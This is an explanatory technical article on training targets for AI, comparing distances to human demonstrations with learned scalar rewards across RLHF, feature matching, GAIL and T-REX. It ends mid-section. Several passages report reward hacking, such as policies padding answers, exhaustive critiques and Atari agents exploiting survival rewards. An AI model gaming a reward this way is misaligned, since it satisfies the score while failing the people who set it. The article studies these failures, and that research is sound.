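# Distance to demonstrations versus learned scalar rewards as training targets for AI

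## Two ways to turn human examples and judgements into a training target

Training adjusts a machine-learning system's internal numbers to raise or lower a chosen quantity, called the training target or objective. The target is easy to state in chess, where the rules determine who won, but people have to supply it for tasks like writing a good summary or walking with a natural gait, because no rule defines success. One way is to record examples of good behaviour and train the system to resemble them, using a measure of similarity as the score. The other is to judge existing behaviour, fit a second model to the judgements, and train the system to get high scores from that model.

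A person can provide an example by summarizing a long forum post in two sentences, or a judgement by reading two machine-written summaries of the post and saying which is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used both summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts and comparisons by paid labellers. They expected judgements to be more useful than examples for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time.

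### Exemplars, features and distances

The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that turns a situation or prompt into actions or text. In the summary task, it is a language model that reads a post and writes a summary. A rollout is a stretch of behaviour or text that the policy produces, such as one summary or one attempt by a robot to open a drawer. An exemplar is a recorded example of the desired behaviour, such as the Reddit user's own summary. It is also called a demonstration or, for text, a reference.

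Comparing a rollout with an exemplar requires a feature map, or embedding, which is a function that turns behaviour or text into a list of numbers. A crude feature map for summaries might give the word count and the share of statements that are correct, so a 40-word summary with 90% of its statements correct becomes (40, 0.9). Modern feature maps produce much longer lists. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) get theirs by running the text through a fixed copy of a language model and recording its internal activity a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers.

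A distance-to-exemplar objective is a training target that scores behaviour by its similarity to exemplars under a chosen measure. With the crude feature map above, the measure could be the squared difference between the behaviour's list of numbers and the exemplar's. A perfect copy of the exemplar has distance zero, which is the best possible score.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model, or learned scalar reward, is a model fitted to human judgements that gives any behaviour a single score. For instance, it might give one summary 2.0 and another 1.0. The judgements usually come as comparisons, so the fit needs an assumption about how a hidden score leads to a visible choice. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives for language models, the probability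 that a judge prefers output a to output b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training then makes the choices that people really made as probable as possible. For each comparison in which a person preferred a to b as a response to prompt x, it lowers

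loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

If the reward model gives the preferred summary 2.0 and the other 1.0, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the model to reverse them. The reward model is normally a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number for the whole text.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is a convention; Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. More importantly, the loss sets no maximum score, so a reward model has no equivalent of the best possible distance, which a copy of the exemplar achieves. For texts unlike any in the comparisons, the reward model's scores depend on how it extrapolates from the pattern it fitted.

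A discriminator needs only exemplars, not comparisons, as a distance does, but it produces a learned score like a reward model's. It is a classifier trained to tell exemplars from the policy's own output. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses the logarithm of the classifier's estimate as the reward, so an answer rated 90 per cent likely to be an exemplar gets a reward of −0.11, and one rated 10 per cent likely gets −2.30.

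### Proxy, gold and the amount of optimization

The proxy reward and the gold reward are both estimates of quality. Training optimizes the proxy reward, while the gold reward stands for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines the gold reward as a number that encodes human preferences and that nobody observes. Experimenters need something they can measure, so they substitute fresh human judgements or a reward model much larger than the one being tested.

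Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward rises while true quality falls. Suppose a policy learns to write longer summaries. The first twenty extra words add missing facts, and proxy and gold reward both rise. The next two hundred repeat those facts. Readers like the summaries less, but the proxy still rises if the reward model has learned to score longer summaries higher. The repetition is an exploit, meaning behaviour that scores well because of an error in the score. Training that produces such behaviour is an instance of reward hacking.

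The simplest way to optimize a score is best-of-N, sampling N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the policy generates sixteen summaries of a post and the user receives the top-scoring one. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's rollouts, and training updates the policy to make the high-scoring ones more probable.

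Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from its start. For each output, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained policy's outputs. If the starting policy chose evenly among four summaries and the trained one always writes the first, the ratio is 4 and the divergence is log 4, or about 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the divergence for best-of-N with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. They conclude that KL divergence is a good measure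 within one optimization method but a poor one for comparing two.

Developers often include the divergence in the reward. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the logarithm of that same ratio from each summary's score, partly to keep the policy's output varied and partly to keep it close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Their starting policy had learned from reference summaries, so this common way of maximizing a learned reward also indirectly favours outputs that resemble examples.

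### Imitating a text and searching for a score

The usual way to train a language model on exemplars is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the words of reference texts. SFT minimizes −log π(y\* | x), where π(y\* | x) is the probability that the policy gives the reference text y\* for prompt x. *NFT* (2025), a paper on training models for mathematics, states the standard result that minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's. SFT is therefore a distance-to-exemplar objective that uses likelihood to measure distance.

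*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the formulas for SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT raises the probability of the expert's text, while reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of texts the policy has just sampled, weighting each by its score. During SFT the policy writes no summaries to be scored, so a strange text that would happen to score well can't enter training. During reinforcement learning, such a text becomes more probable as soon as the policy samples it. Over thousands of updates this amounts to a search for high scores, which finds texts that are wrongly scored highly as well as good answers.

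Despite this safety, SFT has other weaknesses. Jelassi and colleagues explain that the model always continues the reference text in training but has to continue its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts it has rarely seen. Stiennon and colleagues add that likelihood does not distinguish an invented fact from an unlucky choice of synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate poor examples as well as good ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, says that imitation can teach a model anything people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge.

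Reinforcement learning can use any number as its reward, including a similarity score, so distances to demonstrations are not limited to imitation learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes one example. The method converts the policy's output and a reference text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and bases the reward on the cosine of the angle between them. Similarity below a threshold τ earns zero, and similarity s above it earns (s − τ)/(1 − τ). With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a similarity of 0.8 would earn 0.5. A paraphrase with the same embedding as the reference gets the full reward, which likelihood training would not give it, but so does any other text with that embedding, whether or not it is a paraphrase.

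Some similarity measures become unreliable when a policy is optimized against them. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write critiques of pairs of answers and rewarded critiques that resembled those of human annotators. In a check on 49 hand-labelled critiques, the most accurate measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critique also makes. It identified sound critiques 94 per cent of the time. They rejected it for training, partly because of cost and partly because recall tends to cause reward hacking, since a critique that lists every conceivable fault covers all of the human's points. They chose F1 instead, which also penalizes superfluous points. The check is small, but it illustrates that a measure's accuracy on existing texts is generally weak evidence of how reliable it will be when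 a policy optimizes it.

The two families are also less distinct in the mathematics than in practice. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that the SFT loss is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, so a model trained by SFT contains an implicit reward for every token (a word or piece of a word). They recovered that reward and improved the model further by reinforcement learning against it, but the search for high-reward outputs began only with the reinforcement learning.

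### A toy example

Suppose an exemplar answer has 500 words and 90% of its statements are correct, giving it an accuracy of 0.9. Suppose annotators compared answers of 100 to 500 words and mostly preferred the longer one because it left out less. A reward model that is linear in length fits those comparisons well. Let its score be words/500. The first distance below uses only length, ((words − 500)/500)², and the second adds (accuracy − 0.9)². Both distances are negated so that higher is better in every column.

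| Answer | Words | Accuracy | Linear reward | Minus length distance | Minus length-and-accuracy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the exemplar | 500 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded answer | 2,000 | 0.9 | 4.0 | −9 | −9 |
| Invented answer | 500 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Slightly worse answer | 500 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Better answer | 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.01 |

The linear reward extrapolates badly because it keeps rising past 500 words, where annotators compared no answers, so a policy that maximizes it will pad without end. Both distance-based scores peak at 500 words and heavily penalize the padded answer. The linear reward is still a reasonable summary of the data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), annotators in several preference datasets tend to pick the longer response, and methods that remove the effect of length from a reward model can lower its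 accuracy, especially on prompts where people wanted a fuller answer. The problem arises when a policy is optimized against the reward. In one experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning against a reward model increased the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A rescaled reward left the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on that benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8.

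The second failure occurs when the features leave out something that matters. If the distance measures only length, accuracy can fall to zero without increasing the distance, and an invented answer of 500 words scores the same as the exemplar. The linear reward has the same problem, since it doesn't include accuracy either. A distance is therefore only as good as its feature map, because a policy trained to match the measured features can get worse in every other respect.

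Adding accuracy to the distance fixes that problem but introduces the third failure, a ceiling at the exemplar. Because the distance penalizes any departure from the exemplar, even an improvement, an answer with accuracy 1.0 now scores below a copy of the exemplar and the same as an answer with accuracy 0.8. A reward model that had learned from comparisons to value accuracy would rank the perfect answer first, even if no annotator had ever seen one. This is also extrapolation, which can lead a policy past its exemplars but can also reward changes that don't improve the answer. With a score of words/500 + 2 × accuracy, for example, raising accuracy from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.2, and so does padding the answer by 100 words.

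### What to ask of each case

Real scores have thousands of features and no table of true values, so identifying which failure occurred requires some details of the experiment. One is what the score measured, including which features or judgements went into it and which aspects of behaviour could change without affecting it. Another is how hard the policy was optimized. A score that gave good results when it was used to pick the best of sixteen samples may fail under long reinforcement learning. KL divergences are not comparable between optimization methods, so a reported value means little unless the method is named.

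Another consideration is what failed and how people detected the failure. A rising proxy reward is not evidence of success by itself, so the evidence has to come from people, a separate gold score or observation of the behaviour.

Finally, it matters whether the reward is frozen or refitted during training. An exploit that works against a frozen reward will keep working, whereas refitting the reward on the policy's latest output can lower the exploit's score. Wiliński and colleagues trained the same starting model with a frozen discriminator and with a refitted one. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 under the frozen reward and stayed near 648 under the refitted one.

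## Copying a driver by matching average features

A highway driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the curb and a wish not to change lanes too often. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward that weighted these correctly. Instead, they used feature matching: they recorded a driver and trained a policy until its average features were close to the driver's. Replaying the driver's path would not work because the traffic is different every time.

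In the simulator, a car travels along a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. The policy can steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The feature map has 15 entries, of which five are for the lane or verge the car is in and ten are for the distance to the nearest car in its lane, with zero meaning a collision.

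One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. A third kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars, a fourth drove off the road and returned to hit cars, and the fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. Because some styles were dangerous, the researchers could tell whether the method copied the driver or just drove well.

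### Feature expectations and the algorithm

A state s is the situation at one moment, and φ(s) is its list of features. The feature expectations of a policy π are the totals it accumulates on average during a drive:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later moments less weight. With γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, so dividing the totals by 100 turns them into averages.

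Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The expected total reward, or value, of a policy is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights. The algorithm looks for such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. The length of w (the square root of the sum of its squares) may not exceed 1.
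3. Stop if the margin is at most a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ, measure its feature expectations and return to step 2.

The method produces a collection of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or build a mixture that selects a policy at random at the start of each drive. If a driver splits every trip evenly between two lanes, a mixture can match the driver's average features by spending half its trips entirely in one lane and half in the other, although no single trip then resembles the driver's.

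For each of the five driving styles, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. They report that each policy drove in the style of its demonstration. The table gives the share of time that the nice and nasty drivers and their copies spent in collisions and in each position.

| | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
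| Nice driver | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| Nice policy | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| Nasty driver | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| Nasty policy | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |

The nasty policy matched the driver less closely, spending 32% of its time in the middle lane compared with the driver's 47%. It also crashed more than the driver. The extra crashes increase its distance from the driver's demonstrations, even though they would raise its score under a reward for collisions.

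### The guarantee, with numbers

Suppose the policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights w of length at most 1, the two values then differ by

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The bars ‖ ‖ denote length. The first inequality holds because the dot product w · v of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The guarantee therefore holds for every reward in the family, so nobody has to find out which one the driver had in mind.

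On the six features in the table, the gap between the nice driver and the nice policy has length 0.051. A reward of −0.8 for a collision and +0.6 for being in the right lane has weights of length 1. Under this reward, the driver receives 0.6 × 0.5983 = 0.359 per moment, and the policy receives 0.6 × 0.6041 − 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.362. The difference of 0.003 is well within the bound of 0.051.

The bound also requires accurate averages for the expert. Abbeel and Ng derive a number of demonstrations that is enough even in the worst case. For 15 features, an error of 0.05 per moment and 95% confidence, that number is about 77,000, but they used one two-minute drive per style. The formula is probably very pessimistic. In a separate grid-navigation test with a known reward, the method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions. The driving experiment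 had no known reward, so Abbeel and Ng judged the results by checking that the averages matched and watching the driving themselves.

### Rewards outside the features

The guarantee fails when the true reward depends on something that the features omit. Abbeel and Ng mention that drivers want to avoid frequent lane changes, yet none of the 15 features records a lane change. Two drivers on an empty road could each spend 60 seconds in the right lane and 60 in the middle lane, with one changing lanes once and the other changing every second, 119 times in all. Their average features would be the same (ignoring the discount), so the distance between them would be zero, but a passenger would strongly prefer the driver who changed lanes once.

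Training will even favour weaving if it brings another average, such as the distance to the next car, closer to the driver's. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest error, in any state, of the best linear approximation to the true reward. This bound is reassuring if the features miss a slight preference, but too loose to help if they miss something important.

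Adding more features of the same kind may not fix the problem. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a trajectory that visits the subgoals in reverse order scores as highly as the correct one under a frame-by-frame comparison.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that even with the right features, the guarantee means the policy does almost as well as the expert but also almost as badly. They propose labeling each feature as good or bad in advance. A policy that beats the expert on every good feature then has a higher value under any positive weights, so training can aim to surpass the expert. The labels have to be correct, though. If designers labeled collisions bad, for example, the method could no longer copy the nasty driver.

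### A distance as the worst case over many rewards

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is exact when the weights point in the same direction as the gap. For the nice policy, dividing the gap by its length gives weights of 0.83 on the left lane, −0.50 on the middle lane, −0.21 on the right verge and −0.11 on the right lane, with the other two close to zero. Under this reward the driver outscores the policy by 0.051, which is the distance itself, and no other weights of length at most 1 produce a larger lead. In general,

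max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of w · (μ_E − μ(π)) = ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖

Minimizing this distance is therefore the same problem as doing well against the least favourable reward in a family, and a different family gives a different distance. Ho and Ermon (2016) show in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that if the feature weights must be positive and add up to 1, the distance is the largest shortfall on any single feature. According to Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, rewards that change only gradually between nearby states give the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport.

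The equivalence holds only while the reward can change with the policy. If a developer froze the weights above and used reinforcement learning to find the best policy for them on these six features, that policy would spend all its time in the left lane, where the driver spent 13% of the time. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the next round would find weights that penalize the left lane, and the excess would disappear.

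Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extend the argument beyond linear rewards. Let J(π) be the policy's value under the true reward and J_f(π) its value under a candidate reward f. If the true reward belongs to a family F, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over f in F of [J_f(π_E) − J_f(π)]

They treat the right-hand side as a game in which one player chooses the policy to shrink the gap and the other, a discriminator, chooses f to widen it. If the policy player can reproduce the expert exactly, it can reduce the gap to zero.

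They also use this framework to compare matching with behavioural cloning, the counterpart of SFT for actions, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. For a task of T steps and a matching error of ε, their bound on the loss is 2εT for matching the policy's own rollouts and 2εT² for cloning. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bounds are 0.2 and 20. In the example that produces the difference, a single mistake sends the learner over a cliff, and it stays at the bottom for the rest of the task. Cloning doesn't measure the loss from staying there because the expert never fell, but comparing whole rollouts does.

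Matching rollouts has a better bound than cloning, but the search is harder. In a branching task with 5 actions and 10 steps, it may require searching 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences, while cloning involves 10 separate choices among 5 actions.

### Choosing among policies that match

The two drivers on the empty road show that many policies can have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that many rewards also explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which anything is optimal. They choose the distribution over paths that matches the expert's averages and is otherwise as spread out as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is

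P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the sum of the features along the path and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path 2.7 times as likely. If the choice is limited to two paths, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula used to fit reward models to comparisons.

Training chooses the weights w that maximize the probability of the demonstrated paths. Each step changes w in proportion to the expert's feature counts minus the model's, so training stops when the two match. The same calculation therefore maximizes likelihood, matches the expert's features and learns a scalar reward.

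Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips outside the training data. On average, the most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. A rival model that assigned probabilities to individual turns reached 77.3%, so assigning probabilities to whole paths improved the match only slightly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later version of the method the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring rewards from behaviour.

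Maximum entropy determines which policy to use among those that match the average features, but it does not make up for missing features. On the empty road, if the car could switch lanes every second and the lane shares were the only features, every sequence of lanes would be equally likely. The average drive would contain about 60 lane changes, even if the demonstrator had made only one. The taxi model avoids this problem because it counts turns.

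### GAIL: learning the features with a discriminator

Ho and Ermon replaced the hand-made features with a discriminator, in this case a neural network that takes a state and an action as its input. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), solves

min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

Here D(s, a) is the estimated probability that action a in state s came from the policy, and E_π and E_πE are averages over the policy's and the expert's behaviour. H(π) is the policy's entropy, and λ sets how strongly training favours varied behaviour. Each training round collects new rollouts from the policy, updates D to better distinguish them from the expert's behaviour, and then uses reinforcement learning to lower the policy's expected cost, where each action costs log D(s, a).

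*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives the best classifier, which depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies. If the policy takes an action in some state three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the cost is −0.29. If it takes the action a third as often, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39, so training makes the action more common. With the best D, the objective without its entropy term equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. GAIL's objective is therefore a distance to the exemplar, but the policy trains directly on a learned scalar. The network's last layer takes a weighted sum of 100 internal features, and training adjusts both the features and the weights.

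Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using each task's known reward as the gold score. The table compares GAIL on four walking and running tasks with behavioural cloning and with matching average features under linear rewards, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

| Task (demonstrations) | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Linear matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
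| HalfCheetah (25) | −282 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 |
| Ant (25) | −70 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

Linear matching equalled the expert on Hopper but did far worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ho and Ermon explain that such methods generally fail to imitate when no reward in the family explains the expert's behaviour. GAIL's flexible discriminator largely removed that limitation. Researchers later used discriminators to give simulated characters natural movement. But on Reacher, an arm-control task, GAIL with four demonstrations and no entropy term scored −67 on average, against −11 for cloning and −43 for random actions. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

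A GAIL discriminator is useful only in relation to the current policy. Xiao and colleagues note that it outputs 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert, so the final network can't serve as a reward for training another policy. Keeping the reward fixed from the start can also make training fail. Swamy and colleagues describe SQIL as a special case of their algorithm AdRIL in which the discriminator never updates. In their experiments, SQIL's performance collapsed and AdRIL's did not.

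Refitting a discriminator while the policy changes can make training unstable. To avoid this, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) returned to the average-feature gap in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*. Their method learns the features from the policy's experience and repeatedly uses the current gap as the reward weights, so it needs no discriminator. With one demonstration per task and no record of the expert's actions, it scored 16% higher on average than competing methods across ten simulated control tasks. The learned features must still be rich enough to express the expert's reward, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is generally impossible to ensure without privileged information.

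## Atari agents trained on rewards learned from rankings and preferences

Feature matching trains a policy to equal the demonstrator, so a weak demonstrator produces a weak policy. Syed and Schapire could aim higher only because designers labelled each feature as good or bad in advance. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead trained a neural network to infer a reward from a ranking of poor demonstrations. They tested their method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), on three simulated robots and eight Atari video games. The games suit this test because experimenters can hide the score from the policy and use it as the gold reward.

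### How T-REX learns from a ranking

For each game, Brown and colleagues trained a separate agent on the real score. They recorded 12 complete games at successive stages of its training, as it slowly improved from a beginner's level, and ranked the games by score. They blanked out the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the reward model could not use them.

The reward model takes four consecutive frames, s, and outputs a number r(s). Training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as for texts, except that the score of a segment of play is the sum of r(s) over that segment.

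Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so for most Atari games Brown and colleagues cut 6,000 pairs of shorter segments from them. They ranked each segment by the demonstration it came from, which mislabels some pairs, such as when the best moment of a poor demonstration is paired with the worst moment of a good one. The segment from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the other, which favours rewards that rise as a game progresses. They then froze the reward model and trained a new policy against it for 50 million frames.

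The table compares the results with the best demonstration and with two imitation methods, BCO (which clones behaviour from video alone) and GAIL. Each score is the average from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
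| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Comparing it with the imitation scores exaggerates its advantage, since a perfect copy of the best game would have matched that game's score. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, ran a stronger baseline that cloned recorded actions. This baseline scored 29.8 in Breakout and 83 in Enduro, close to its demonstrator's averages of 34.5 and 86. Their method, D-REX, needs no human ranking. It adds random actions to a cloned policy, assumes that noisier play is worse, and then applies T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, scoring 95 in Breakout and 248 in Enduro.

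Two of T-REX's seven wins are weak evidence of extrapolation. In Pong, the policy still lost on average, and the reward model gave high scores to long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, the predicted rewards matched the true scores poorly, but the policy happened to find a repeatable way to score by making the enemy Coily jump off the edge. In the other five games, the reward model's predictions were also accurate for play much better than any demonstration. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes T-REX as a way to recover near-optimal behaviour already in the data, but this does not fit Breakout, where the policy scored almost seven times as much as the best demonstration.

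Noisy rankings reduced T-REX's performance less than might be expected. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare videos of the same games, and the workers' majority choices agreed with the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX trained on these rankings still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

### Why a ranking gives a direction

Suppose three Breakout players break 10, 20 and 30 bricks. A policy trained to match their average has a target of 20 bricks, and one trained to copy the best player has a target of 30. For both, breaking 60 bricks counts as an error. But a reward of w × bricks can reproduce the players' ranking only if w is positive, so breaking 60 bricks earns more reward than any demonstration.

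With more features, each comparison requires w · (Φ_better − Φ_worse) > 0, where Φ is the sum of a game's features. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere and half of the possible directions for w. Brown, Goo and Niekum calculate that log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) random comparisons are enough to remove x% of the ambiguity, so seven would remove 99%.

Comparisons between successive stages of one learner are not random, however. If the three Breakout games lasted 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 frames, a reward for each frame survived would fit the ranking as well as a reward for each brick. But the brick reward would lead an agent to clear the wall, while the survival reward would lead it to stay in the game as long as possible, even without hitting anything.

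Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove that a policy will beat the demonstrations if

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

J is again the value under the true reward, ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest gap between the trained policy's feature expectations and those of the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the last term is 10, so the demonstrator's value must be more than 10 points below the best policy's. This condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor, but it is hard to check because ε covers every state, including those that no demonstration visited.

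### Better play and errors beyond the data

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, found the survival problem in real games. Using the same 12 demonstrations per game, they sampled many rewards compatible with the ranking and averaged the predictions. In Beam Rider, a competent policy that scored 2,587 points had a predicted return of 57.6. A hand-written policy that did nothing scored zero but had a predicted return of 102.5, because its game continued for 99,994 steps until the emulator timed out. Reinforcement learning on the averaged reward produced a policy that scored much higher in the same game, averaging 5,505 points.

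They hoped to detect such errors by checking how far the sampled rewards disagreed. For the idle Beam Rider policy, the fifth percentile of the predicted returns was −1,557, a clear warning. But in Breakout, the check also flagged a policy that played well. The fifth percentile was −370 for a policy that scored 401 points and 1.0 for one that never released the ball. The demonstrators had never reached the top layers of bricks, so the data contained no evidence that hitting them was good. Brown and colleagues then added one game by each policy to the ranking, with the strong one at the top and the idle one at the bottom. After refitting, the strong policy's average predicted return rose from 98 to 607, while the idle policy's fell from 41 to −5.

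More comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. In one task, feeding a person with a spoon, the reward model predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, but policies trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for policies trained on the true reward. Almost all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to give more reward for a lower signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative behind it. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Distance to a successful demonstration would have increased once the spoon passed the mouth.

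Games with several goals are also difficult for T-REX. It scored zero in Hero, a maze game where players blow up walls, rescue people and fight enemies. With demonstrations from human novices, it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, another maze game, but beat the best human in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. *SPLASH!* (2025), which builds on D-REX, suggests that complex rewards are hard to learn and that different parts of a long task are not comparable.

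The T-REX loss is still in use. *TROFI* (2025) uses it to add rewards to recorded behaviour, and *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies it to language-model agents.

### Combining demonstrations with preferences

T-REX needs a range of demonstrations from bad to better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used games by an expert tester and collected comparisons during training. Their procedure had five steps:

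1. Pretrain the policy to choose the tester's actions.
2. Let the policy play, and ask an annotator to pick the better of two 1.7-second clips, 500 times.
3. In some experiments, add pairs that automatically rank a clip by the tester above one by the policy.
4. Fit a reward model to all the pairs.
5. Train the policy on this reward for 100,000 steps, collect comparisons of its latest play, refit the reward model and repeat, for 500 rounds in total.

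Throughout training, an extra term in the loss favoured the tester's actions over the alternatives, so the policy was trained both to match the demonstrations and to maximize the learned reward. In most experiments, a program that compared true scores replaced the human annotator. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough for agents to outperform pure imitation in seven of nine games. The demonstrations mattered most in games where random play rarely scores. Without them, policies made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The table gives results for the full schedule with automatic pairs. Its last column gives results for the same learning algorithm trained on the true score.

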